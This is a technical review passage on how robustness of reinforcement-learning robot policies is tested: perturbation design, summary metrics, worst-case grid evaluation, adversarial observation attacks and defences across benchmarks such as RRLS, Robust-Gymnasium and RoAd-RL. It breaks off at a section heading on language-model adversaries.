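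The translation doesn't guarantee an equivalent test. A delay of one control step lasts 8 milliseconds on the Hopper but 20 milliseconds on the G1, a humanoid robot that receives 50 commands a second. Writing the delay in milliseconds doesn't solve the problem, because 8 milliseconds is 0.4 of a step on the G1 and the action buffer accepts only whole steps. Adapters also differ in what they cover. The one for Isaac Lab handles dynamics, actions and latency, so the noisy sensors in the table above would need extra code.

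### One control step of the Hopper

Chen and colleagues test each of the three perturbations in the table separately, but the following example applies all three at once to a single step in mid-air. Its states, commands and random draws are invented, while the task's rules come from the Farama Foundation.

Gravity falls from 9.81 to 7.85 m/s² and stays there all episode. At the start of the step, the observation disruptor adds a separate random number to each of the 11 readings:

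| Reading | True value | Noise | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height (m) | 1.30 | +0.06 | 1.36 |
| Torso angle (rad) | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Thigh joint angle (rad) | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Leg joint angle (rad) | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.53 |
| Foot joint angle (rad) | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.45 |
| Forward velocity (m/s) | 2.00 | −0.04 | 1.96 |
| Vertical velocity (m/s) | −0.50 | +0.09 | −0.41 |
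| Torso rotation (rad/s) | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Thigh joint rotation (rad/s) | −1.50 | +0.11 | −1.39 |
| Leg joint rotation (rad/s) | 2.20 | −0.17 | 2.03 |
| Foot joint rotation (rad/s) | −3.00 | +0.02 | −2.98 |

These readings show the torso leaning the opposite way from its true lean. The policy uses them to compute the command aₜ = (0.2, 0.5, −0.3) for the thigh, leg and foot motors. The buffer holds this command until the next step, so the error in the lean does not affect the motors yet. They receive the previous command, ãₜ = (0.6, −0.4, 0.2), which the policy computed 8 milliseconds earlier from a different set of noisy readings.

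The simulator now applies ãₜ for four substeps, starting from the true state. If the Hopper's centre of mass was falling at 0.500 m/s, its speed reaches 0.563 m/s by the end of the step, compared with 0.578 m/s under nominal gravity. The difference of about 0.016 m/s is less than a sixth of the standard deviation of the sensor noise, so the agent can't detect the weak gravity from one reading. But the effect builds up over a jump. A Hopper that leaves the ground at the same speed stays in the air 25% longer than under nominal gravity, so a policy trained under nominal gravity would be tuned to an earlier landing.

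If the torso moved forward by 16 millimetres, the reward is 1 for staying upright, plus 0.016/0.008 = 2 for speed, minus 0.001 × (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04) for the torques. The total is 2.99944. The torque penalty uses the command the motors executed, not the one the agent just chose. The agent receives this reward unchanged because none of the three perturbations acts on rewards.

### Small choices that change the test

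The noise in this example is in absolute units, so every reading gets an error of about the same numerical size, which matters more for some sensors than for others. In the Farama Foundation's rules for Hopper-v5, an episode ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians. With a standard deviation of 0.10, an upright Hopper will appear to be past that limit about once every 22 steps. The episode continues because the rule uses the true angle, but the policy may try to correct a fall that isn't happening. The same noise is a minor error when it is added to the reading for a foot rotating at 3 radians per second.

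The alternative is to scale the noise to each reading's usual spread. Suppose the torso angle typically varies by 0.05 radians and the foot's rotation by 5 radians per second. Relative noise of 0.10 would then have a standard deviation of 0.005 for the angle, 20 times smaller than before, and 0.5 for the foot, five times larger. Chen and colleagues test three configurations with 0.10 in their names: both of these versions, and uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of only 0.058.

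Gu and colleagues call σ the variance when they define Gaussian noise but the standard deviation in their experiments. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32. They presumably meant the standard deviation, since the Robust-Gymnasium code uses σ that way. The code also draws one random number and adds it to all 27 of the Ant's readings, whereas the reinforcement learning library ObjectRL draws separate noise for each motor.

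The effect of action noise depends on whether it is applied before or after commands outside a motor's range are clipped (cut back to the limit). Suppose the policy network outputs 1.4 for a motor whose limit is 1, and an adversary subtracts 0.2. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.2, which clips to 1, so the perturbation has no effect. If clipping comes first, the motor receives 0.8. Chen and colleagues use both orders in different configurations. A policy that often runs its motors at full power will look more robust when the perturbation comes before clipping.

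How often the suite draws a new value can matter even more. Suppose gravity varies uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal. With a new draw at every control step, a 0.3-second flight includes about 37 draws, and their mean will usually be within 4% of nominal, so the Hopper moves almost as it does normally. With one draw per episode, the test is much harder because gravity can stay close to 0.8 times nominal throughout. RobustRLlib therefore draws random physical parameters at the start of an episode and sensor noise at every step. It also has a bias operator, which keeps the same sensor error for a whole episode, like a badly calibrated instrument.

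The order of perturbations also matters for sensors. Suppose readings arrive every 8 milliseconds and the delay is 4 milliseconds, so the agent receives the midpoint between two readings. If the noise is added before the delay, the midpoint averages two independent errors, which reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.07, whereas noise added after the delay stays at 0.10. Some pairs of perturbations, such as a fixed offset and random noise, give the same result in either order. But if a paper lists its perturbations without their order, readers may not be able to repeat the test.

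### Why reward noise affects only learning

A trained policy chooses its action from the observation alone, aₜ ~ π(· | s̃ₜ). Changing the reward after training therefore can't change the robot's behaviour, unless the policy takes recent rewards as an input.

During training, however, rewards determine how the network's weights change. Chen and colleagues therefore disturb rewards only in training and then test the policy on the nominal task. They add Gaussian, uniform or constant errors. In a separate experiment, they withhold rewards and deliver the sum every 4, 16, 32 or 64 steps. With an interval of 64, the agent gets one number for about half a second of movement and has to work out which of its 64 actions contributed to it. Gu and colleagues call one of their experiments a "post-training attack on reward", but they too add the noise in training and remove it for the test.

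If a suite calculated scores from the disturbed rewards instead of the true ones, the scores could change even if the robot's movement didn't. An error of +0.5 per step would add 500 points to a full Hopper episode. In training, the same error can change what the agent learns. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the extra 0.5 per step makes staying upright more valuable relative to moving fast, and the agent may learn a slower, safer gait.

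## What does a robustness score measure?

Researchers test a policy under many conditions and then have to summarize its returns in a few numbers. The summary they choose can change which training method looks best.

Suppose a trained Hopper runs with five levels of sensor noise and earns these invented mean returns:

| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
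| Mean return | 3,000 | 2,800 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 |

Here are five common scores for the same test:

| Score | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | lowest mean return in any tested environment | 400 |
| Average-case score | mean return over all tested environments | 1,800 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 40% | mean of the worst 40% of outcomes | 600 |
| Retention at noise 0.10 | perturbed return divided by nominal return | 0.67 |
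| Normalised area under the curve | average height of the curve of return against severity, divided by nominal return | 0.61 |

CVaR lies between the first two scores. It equals the average when the share is 100% and the worst case when the share shrinks to a single environment. Some training methods also use CVaR, and *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) gives EPOpt as an example.

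The worst-case score is the lowest mean return in any environment, so it can hide bad episodes within an environment. If an agent earns 3,000 in nine out of ten episodes and nothing in the tenth, and does so in every environment, its worst-case score is 2,700, but its CVaR at 10%, calculated over single episodes, is 0. A paper that reports CVaR should therefore specify whether it is calculated over environments or episodes.

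The area under the curve depends on where the severity axis ends. Joining the five points above with straight lines gives an average height of 1,825, or 0.61 of the nominal return. If the test had stopped at a noise level of 0.10, the same policy would have scored 0.88.

### Retention can favour the weaker agent

An agent that loses a larger share of its return under perturbation can still be the better choice in both the nominal and perturbed environments. Suppose a perturbation reduces one agent's return from 1,000 to 900 and another's from 3,000 to 1,500. The first agent looks much more robust because it retains 90% of its return and the second only 50%, but the second earns more in both environments.

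The area under the curve has the same weakness when it is divided by the nominal return, as in RoAd-RL. In the lunar landing game, the PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks, which would mean the attacks helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The PPO agent was weak to begin with, and small perturbations sometimes improved its play by accident.

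In RoAd-RL's highway results, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with every defence and with none. A policy that ignored its observations and always chose the same action would produce this pattern. RoAd-RL can also compute CVaR and the worst-percentile return, but the main results table contains only the normalised area.

Retention works better for comparing perturbations of a single policy, since the nominal return is then the same for every perturbation. Chen and colleagues use it this way for a robot policy that takes camera images as input. The policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur. The nominal return must still be positive, because an agent whose return falls from −100 to −200 would have a retention of 2 even though its performance got worse.

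### Stated objectives and reported scores

A robustness benchmark doesn't necessarily measure worst-case performance. Robust-Gymnasium's objective is an expected return, with no minimum over an uncertainty set. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR, worst-case performance and average performance as alternatives, but they mostly report the return in the test environment. The benchmark partly tests the worst case only if the user chooses an adversarial disruptor, and how severe that test is depends on the adversary.

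RobustRLlib's stated objective and main score don't match. Chen and colleagues begin with the max-min objective, but their main comparison averages normalised scores over the configurations for each factor, then over factors, then over tasks. If a task has five factors with ten configurations each, a 100-point drop in one configuration lowers a policy's score for the task by only 2 points. The average is useful for describing typical performance, but finding the worst case requires the individual results.

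### The RRLS comparison

RRLS reports both the worst case and the average on the same environments, so its results show how much the choice between them matters. Its six tasks have uncertainty sets of one, two or three physical parameters (at most two for the pendulum). The table gives the hardest set for each task, with nominal values in brackets.

| Task | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
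|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.00) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup | torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
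| Walker | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |
| InvertedPendulum | pole mass 1.0–31.0 (4.90) | cart mass 1.0–11.0 (9.42) | none |

The suite builds its test environments by dividing each parameter's range evenly and combining the values in a grid. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, specifies ten values per parameter, which makes 1,000 environments for three parameters, with five episodes in each.

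For the main experiment, Zouitine and colleagues used the three-parameter sets for every task except the pendulum. They compared plain TD3, trained only on nominal physics, with domain randomisation, M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP, all built on TD3. They trained each method for five million steps with ten random seeds. To average over tasks, they rescaled the returns so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, a choice of references with consequences of its own. These are the 2024 results, with the unscaled Hopper returns alongside:

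| Method | Worst case, five tasks | Average case, five tasks | Hopper, worst case | Hopper, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 274 | 1,193 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 245 | 1,688 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | 170 | 276 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69 | 733 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 | 6 | 340 |

M2TD3 scores highest in the worst case, while domain randomisation scores highest on average. RARL scores higher than plain TD3 in the worst case but lower on average.

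Much of this follows from what each method optimises. Domain randomisation optimises almost exactly what the average-case score measures. M2TD3 trains more on the physics where it performs worst, which lowers its return somewhat in easier environments. RARL's adversary can act at every step, so the agent may learn to be cautious even where caution isn't needed. On HalfCheetah, RARL's average return was 207, compared with 2,351 for plain TD3. NR-MDP trains around nominal physics with an adversary that alters only the actions, which apparently prepared it poorly for large changes in mass and friction.

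"Average" here means the average over an even grid, which can be far from typical conditions. The Ant's front left leg has a nominal mass of 0.04. On a grid of ten evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 3.0, the second value is at least 0.3, more than seven times nominal. So at least nine-tenths of the test robots have a very heavy leg.

The worst-case ranking is also less certain than the averages suggest. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 scored 1.0 and domain randomisation scored 0.04, with standard deviations over seeds of 3.32 and 4.1. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that such differences don't support firm conclusions. HumanoidStandup also accounts for most of NR-MDP's poor worst-case average, which rises from −0.58 to about −0.18 without it. Judging by the published standard deviations, Ant is the only task on which M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is more than twice its standard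 error.

A robot can get a high normalised score and still fail at its task. A Hopper that stays upright for a full episode earns about 1,000 points from the upright bonus alone. The best worst-case return on Hopper was M2TD3's 274, so even M2TD3's Hopper usually fell early in its worst environment.

### Later results on these sets

In the companion paper, Zouitine and colleagues ran new methods through the same test. Their TC-M2TD3, a version of M2TD3 whose training adversary can change the physics only slowly, scored 1.02 on the worst case and 2.91 on the average. It matched M2TD3 on the worst case and beat domain randomisation on the average, the measures on which those methods were strongest. Its results were uneven, though, and on Ant its worst-case score was −0.06, no better than plain TD3's.

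Few published results after 2024 appear to use exactly these sets. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains only on nominal physics and outperforms both M2TD3 and domain randomisation when physical parameters change. Its scores can't be added directly to the table above, because its five tasks include Reacher, which RRLS lacks, and its domain randomisation uses PPO instead of TD3.

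### What a grid of environments misses

A grid with n values for each of d parameters contains n^d environments. With ten values per parameter, that is 10 environments for one parameter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Testing one policy for five episodes of up to 1,000 steps in each of 1,000 environments can take five million steps, as many as training it. RRLS lets users change 13 masses on the Ant, and a grid with ten values for each would contain ten trillion environments.

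A grid can also miss the true worst point. If friction takes ten evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 3.0, the lowest two are 0.10 and 0.42. A policy could fail badly at 0.25 without the test detecting it. This error always makes the policy look better than it is, because the lowest return on the grid can't be below the lowest return in the whole set.

Noise pushes the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy has the same true mean return in all 1,000 environments, and its return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 300. With five episodes per environment, each measured mean has a standard error of 300/√5, or about 134. Some of the measured means will be too low by chance, and the worst-case score is the lowest of them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard errors below the true mean, which makes the score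 about 435 points too low.

This bias grows with the size of the grid. In the same example, it is about 206 points for 10 environments and 336 for 100. A policy would appear to get worse if a researcher varied three parameters instead of one, even if none of the added environments were harder. Averaging over training seeds doesn't remove the bias if each seed contributes its own minimum, since those minima are all too low.

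The example is deliberately extreme. If one environment is much harder than the rest, its score will almost always be the minimum and the bias will be small. The bias is largest for a policy that performs about equally well everywhere, which is the kind of policy a robustness test should identify. The standard deviation of 300 is also invented. A TD3 policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so the variation between test episodes comes mainly from the starting position. This variation may be small when the robot runs steadily and large when it is close to falling.

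Researchers can remove most of this bias with little extra computation by using the first five episodes only to find the worst environment, then running new episodes there and reporting the new mean. In the example, the new mean would be correct on average. CVaR also reduces the bias, since the worst 10% of the 1,000 means would be about 235 points too low on average, compared with 435 for the minimum.

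### Searching for the worst environment

Instead of testing every point on a grid, an algorithm can search for bad physics. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, built a training method around such a search, called IWOCS (incremental worst-case search). It works roughly like this:

1. Train an ordinary SAC policy on the nominal physics.
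2. Search the uncertainty set for the physics that gives the current policy its lowest return.
3. Train another SAC policy for that physics and add it to the collection.
4. Form a combined policy. In each state, every stored policy proposes an action and its critic estimates the return. The robot follows the policy with the lowest estimate, so it acts as if the worst known physics applied.
5. Search again, and stop when the search finds nothing worse than the combined policy already expects.

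A critic can be badly wrong in states that were absent from its training. IWOCS therefore ignores a stored policy wherever its model of the physics predicts the next state poorly, and uses a policy trained with domain randomisation if no stored policy is usable.

The team tried two kinds of search. One used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that concentrates each batch of candidates around the most promising ones from the previous batch. It tested 100 candidates in each of six rounds. The other was a grid search. On the scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, IWOCS averaged 1.88 with CMA-ES and 2.04 with the grid.

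That doesn't show that grids find physics settings that are worse for the policy, because the final test also used a grid. A policy trained against bad points on a grid has an advantage in such a test, and any weakness that CMA-ES found between the points would not affect the result. The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. A search with 600 candidates evaluates more environments than a grid of 100 for two parameters, but fewer than a grid of 1,000 for three. For six parameters, the grid would need a million.

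The published search results for HumanoidStandup also show how a grid can miss the edge of a set. They are consistent with ranges of 0.1 to 8 for one mass and 0.1 to 16 for the other, each divided into ten equal segments and tested only at the start of each segment. The largest values tested were therefore 7.21 and 14.41. In all ten runs, the first search selected this pair as the worst case. The real worst case may well lie in the part of the range that the grid left out.

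The IWOCS averages also depend heavily on one robot, Hopper. IWOCS with CMA-ES scored 6.34 and 4.64 on the two Hopper uncertainty sets. Its average over all eleven sets is 1.88, which falls to about 1.08 without those two. The method did badly on Ant, perhaps because a nearly weightless robot moves so chaotically that training on it yields little useful experience.

These scores can't go into the RRLS table either, even though the formula and many of the parameter ranges are the same. Zouitine and colleagues took their baseline results from the 2022 paper on M2TD3. On the three-parameter Ant set, RARL scores −1.28 in that paper and 0.44 in RRLS, which reimplemented RARL on a different base learner.

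### Fixed physics and changing physics

So far, the physics has stayed fixed during each episode, which researchers call the static model. In the dynamic model, an adversary can choose new physics at every step. It could still keep the physics the same, so the dynamic worst case is never better than the static one, and it can be much worse.

Suppose the Hopper's torso is either heavy or light, and a policy earns these invented rewards in the two phases of a hop:

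| Phase | Heavy torso | Light torso |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 2 | 5 |
| Take-off | 5 | 1 |
| Whole hop | 7 | 6 |

If the torso's mass stays fixed, the reward is lowest when the torso is light, at 6. An adversary that can change the mass makes the torso light for take-off and heavy for landing, which lowers the reward to 3.

The two worst cases are equal if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning it allows a separate choice of physics for every state and action. Such a set would include a fixed robot that is always heavy when landing and light when taking off. The static worst case would then also be 3, since the adversary could pick that robot at the start.

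The RRLS sets are boxes, with separate ranges for friction and each mass, but they aren't rectangular in this sense because the same torso mass applies in every state.

Zouitine and colleagues quote the underlying result from Garud Iyengar's 2005 paper on robust dynamic programming. The result applies only to stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. A policy with memory can do better when the physics are fixed, because it can detect them from earlier steps. Iyengar focused on the dynamic model partly because finding the best policy for the static model is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

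Many robust methods, including RARL and M2TD3, build on the dynamic model, but the RRLS grid tests fixed physics. This mismatch may partly explain RARL's poor average scores. IWOCS trains for the static model directly, but its uncertainty sets aren't rectangular and it isn't guaranteed to find the best robust policy.

A grid can't measure the dynamic worst case, because the adversary chooses a whole sequence of changes and there are far too many possible sequences to test. Researchers train an adversary instead. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL and NR-MDP agents, each against the adversary it had trained with. On Hopper, NR-MDP scored 3,140 and RARL 1,040, although RARL had scored higher on the worst-case grid. The researchers caution that this doesn't make NR-MDP better, since the two adversaries had different powers. Curi and colleagues use a stricter procedure, freezing the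 finished policy and then training a new adversary against it.

### Limiting the speed of change

Real physics often falls between the two models. A rod wears down or a load shifts, but neither changes completely every few milliseconds. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues therefore limit the distance that the physical parameters can move in one step:

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L

Here ψₜ is the list of parameters at step t, with each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If L is 0, the physics is fixed. With three parameters, an L of √3 or more allows a jump between any two points in the set, which is the fully dynamic case. The team used L = 0.001, so a parameter takes at least a full episode of 1,000 steps to cross its range.

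They trained a new adversary against each finished policy under this limit, for five million steps. The last column below gives the results, and the other two repeat the fixed-physics scores:

| Method | Fixed physics, worst case | Fixed physics, average | Slowly changing physics, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
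| TC-M2TD3 | 1.02 | 2.91 | 2.90 |

Domain randomisation does worse than M2TD3 on the fixed worst case but better against the slow adversary. The last column looks much more like the average than like the fixed worst case. One likely reason is that the slow adversary has to start from a given point in the set. If that point is mild, the adversary may spend most of the episode moving towards the physics that hurts the agent most, whereas the fixed worst-case test starts there.

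TC-M2TD3 had an advantage in this test because it had trained against an adversary with the same speed limit. But two other agents provide good evidence that training against an unrealistically fast adversary hurts performance. Both were versions of M2TD3 that could read the true physical parameters, and they differed only in whether the training adversary had a speed limit. The one trained with the limit scored 3.07 against the slow adversary, and the other scored 1.39.

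The right limit depends on the parameter. With L = 0.001, the Hopper's friction can change by at most 0.0029 per step, or about 0.36 per second. That rate is plausible for a surface that slowly gets wet, but a robot that steps from a dry floor onto ice experiences a much larger change all at once.

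## How strong must an adversary be for a test to count?

A trained adversary can ruin the performance of an agent that random noise hardly affects. The clearest evidence comes from observation attacks, which falsify the policy's inputs.

A perturbation budget ε limits how false the readings can be. The usual rule for a true state s and a false state s̃ is

‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single reading may move by more than ε. The customary budget for the Hopper is 0.075. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, rescale each reading by its usual spread first, so 0.075 is about 7.5% of that reading's standard deviation. Other attacks limit the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), where δ₁, δ₂, … are the changes to the individual readings. The same ε is then much stricter, because moving all 11 Hopper readings by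 0.075 gives a length of 0.25.

### From random noise to a trained opponent

The weakest test adds random noise within the budget, and the random errors partly cancel out. If a torque depended equally on all 11 readings, an adversary that pushed every reading in the harmful direction would shift the torque almost six times as far as typical uniform noise would.

Gradient attacks use the policy's own network to find the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each reading would increase some measure of error, such as the distance from the action the policy would normally take. It then moves every reading by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. Both methods maximize error only at the current moment, and the largest change in torque isn't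 necessarily the most damaging, because a small error on landing can make the robot fall while a large one in mid-air may be harmless.

Learned adversaries take later consequences into account. Three are common:

- Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate the long-term return of each action the victim might take. At each step, it looks for a false observation that leads the victim to an action with a low estimate.
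- SA-RL trains the adversary from ATLA, a second agent that outputs the false observations and earns the negative of the victim's reward. In theory it can find the best possible attack, but it has to choose 11 numbers per step for the Hopper and far more for robots with more sensors.
- PA-AD also trains a second agent, but this one chooses the action it wants the victim to take, which is only three numbers for the Hopper. A gradient step then finds a false observation that pushes the victim towards that action.

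*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Hopper agents at ε = 0.075 against all of these attacks except FGSM and PGD, and against two simpler ones. The critic attack lowers an ordinary estimate of the action's value, and the maximal action difference attack changes the policy's output as much as possible.

They compared plain PPO with four defences. SA-PPO adds a penalty, known as SA-Reg, for changing the action when the observation changes slightly. RADIAL-PPO trains on a pessimistic version of the PPO objective. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst-case value of each action and favours actions that stay good under attack. CAR-PPO, their own method, gives more weight to the training samples that are most vulnerable. Mean returns over 50 episodes were:

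| Test | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,081 | 3,518 | 3,254 | 3,629 | 3,566 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 2,835 | 3,170 | 3,546 | 3,537 |
| Critic attack | 2,035 | 3,662 | 3,706 | 3,657 | 3,480 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,763 | 3,045 | 2,558 | 3,048 | 3,484 |
| Robust SARSA | 756 | 1,407 | 1,307 | 1,171 | 1,990 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 1,476 | 993 | 1,452 | 2,977 |
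| PA-AD | 823 | 1,286 | 1,696 | 2,124 | 3,232 |

Plain PPO keeps 95% of its return under random noise but less than 3% under the SA-RL attack. Its return of 79 under SA-RL probably means that the Hopper falls in well under a second. Someone who tested only with random noise would conclude that PPO is robust, and even that it is more robust than SA-PPO.

The learned adversaries also rank the defences differently. Robust SARSA puts SA-PPO ahead of RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, but PA-AD reverses the order of all three. SA-RL does the most damage to PPO and RADIAL-PPO, PA-AD to SA-PPO, and Robust SARSA to WocaR-PPO and CAR-PPO. A benchmark with just one learned adversary would therefore overstate the robustness of some defences.

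### Tuning the adversary

A learned adversary has its own hyperparameters, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned adversary makes its victim look robust. To study how much this matters, Andam and colleagues trained six defences and attacked each with 432 PA-AD adversaries, one for every combination of settings in a grid. They then compared the most damaging 5% of settings (about 22) for each defence. These overlapped little between defences, so the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another.

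Tuning an adversary against one agent and reusing its settings for the others gives the first agent the strongest test, an unfairness that is easy to miss. A small search can also weaken a test. When Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings of Robust SARSA against one defence, none of the searches found an attack as strong as the best from their full grid, although the larger searches came closer.

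The main comparison used 2,328 learned adversaries per agent, from 776 settings with three random seeds each: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust SARSA. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 adversaries.

In the paper's results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, which of two methods does better depends on the adversary. PA-ATLA, which trains its agent against PA-AD adversaries, had a lowest return of 4,701 under SA-RL, compared with 2,155 for Advis, the new method. Under Robust SARSA, PA-ATLA fell to 1,624 and Advis scored 3,190. Advis has the better worst case over all the adversaries (2,155 against 1,624), but a test with SA-RL alone would have put PA-ATLA far ahead.

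The perturbation budget, ε, can matter as much as the choice of adversary. On the Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points under the Robust SARSA attack at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the lead was only 37 points, far less than the variation between episodes.

### Rare failures and tail metrics

Andam and colleagues argue that the mean over adversaries is a poor summary because one effective attack is enough to break an agent. In one comparison of five agents under 432 attacks, an agent that some attacks defeated completely had a higher mean and median than an agent that no attack defeated completely. They recommend reporting the minimum return and the conditional value at risk, which here is the mean return against the most damaging few percent of adversaries.

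That share can also change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when the score covers the worst 2% of adversaries or fewer, and SA-Reg wins when it covers more. Someone who expects a determined attacker should probably use the smallest share, while a larger one makes more sense for less critical uses.

However, their scores leave out a different kind of rare failure. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results. An attack that makes the robot fall in one episode out of five might not lower this score at all.

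Reported scores can also depend on how the agent was selected. Andam and colleagues tried many training settings for each defence, ran the most promising agents against the full set of adversaries, and reported the agent that did best, so its score is probably somewhat too high. They searched at least 90 settings for Advis, their own method, and at most 72 for SA-Reg, which gave Advis more chances to do well. Li and colleagues' results are also sensitive to tuning. One version of CAR-PPO had a worst-case return of 4,303 on Walker2d at the reported value of one coefficient, but 1,098 and 1,362 at the other two values they tried. Testing the selected agent against new adversaries would help in both cases.

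### Combining defences

A companion study, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), shows that the choice of defences to compare also matters. It tested combinations of defences against the same grid of 2,328 adversaries. On Walker2d, the worst-case return was 185 for WocaR alone, 401 for SA-Reg alone and 4,444 for the two combined.

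This is because the two methods do different jobs. WocaR favours actions with good worst-case values, but only SA-Reg directly stops a false observation from changing the action. The researchers derived an upper limit on the return an attack can take away, and it contains a term for each.

The first paper tested Advis and every other method without SA-Reg to exclude its effect, although earlier work commonly added it. Advis led on all three robots in those tests. But WocaR with SA-Reg scores more than twice Advis's 2,155 on Walker2d, and it also does better on HalfCheetah (4,397 against 4,111). On Hopper, Advis still scores higher than every method in the companion study. The absence of SA-Reg also helps explain why WocaR's worst-case return on HalfCheetah is −89 in the first paper but 2,270 in Li and colleagues' tests, where WocaR included an SA-Reg-style penalty.

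The companion study also introduces methods that adjust the strength of the penalty during training to keep the loss from attacks within a chosen share of the return. A stricter limit sometimes made agents less robust. On HalfCheetah, one of these methods scored 4,680 under the Robust SARSA attack with a 20% limit, but only 888 with a 10% limit.

The main obstacle to tests this thorough is computing time. Andam and colleagues put the full set of attacks at 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one robot, because each adversary has to train against the specific agent it attacks.

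### What RoAd-RL tests

RoAd-RL needs much less compute because its attacks require no training. Mohan and colleagues built it from four modules. The policy module turns an observation into an action. The attack module takes the observation and the policy and returns a false observation, which the defence module filters. The metric module computes a score from the recorded episodes.

The experiment tests the six lunar landing and highway driving agents under four attack conditions (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and none), giving 192 combinations. JSMA changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. The five budgets run from 0 to 0.05.

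The table shows some of Mohan and colleagues' results as normalised areas under the curve, where 1 matches the agent's return with no attack or defence. Scores can be negative because a crashed lander can have a negative return.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
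| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. Feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, which seems too coarse for landing. Outlier clipping pulls unusual readings back towards recent ones. The detector replaces suspicious readings with the last ones it accepted, so a false alarm leaves the agent acting on old information. With the detector, the DQN lander scored about −2.02 under all three attacks, which suggests the detector caused most of the damage.

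Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, helped the SAC lander considerably but nearly halved the score of the SAC driver, which the attacks had barely affected. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless describe smoothing as consistently strong. The driver's score may have dropped because the average is a step out of date, which could matter more in traffic.

RoAd-RL's results about harmful defences are fairly convincing, since even weak attacks can expose a defence that breaks the agent. Its good scores are much less informative. All three of its attacks use gradients and none learns to plan ahead, so an agent could score well and still be easy to defeat. In Li and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, plain PPO scored 4,507 under the maximal action difference attack, which also targets only the current step, but 719 and 336 under the learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD.

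RoAd-RL's attacks are also computed from the policy without taking the defence into account. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could push three observations in a row the same way, so that averaging would not cancel the error. PGD also did less damage than FGSM to the DQN lander (0.848 against 0.793), although more steps should normally make an attack stronger. The default settings may be partly responsible, because PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 and so reaches the edge of the budget only if the direction never changes.

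The budgets aren't equal either. RoAd-RL limits the change to each reading for agents with discrete actions, but the overall length of the change for agents with continuous actions. The highway task has 25 readings, so for the same ε, the first rule allows a change up to five times as long as the second. This may be one reason the SAC driver looked so robust.

### A language model as the adversary

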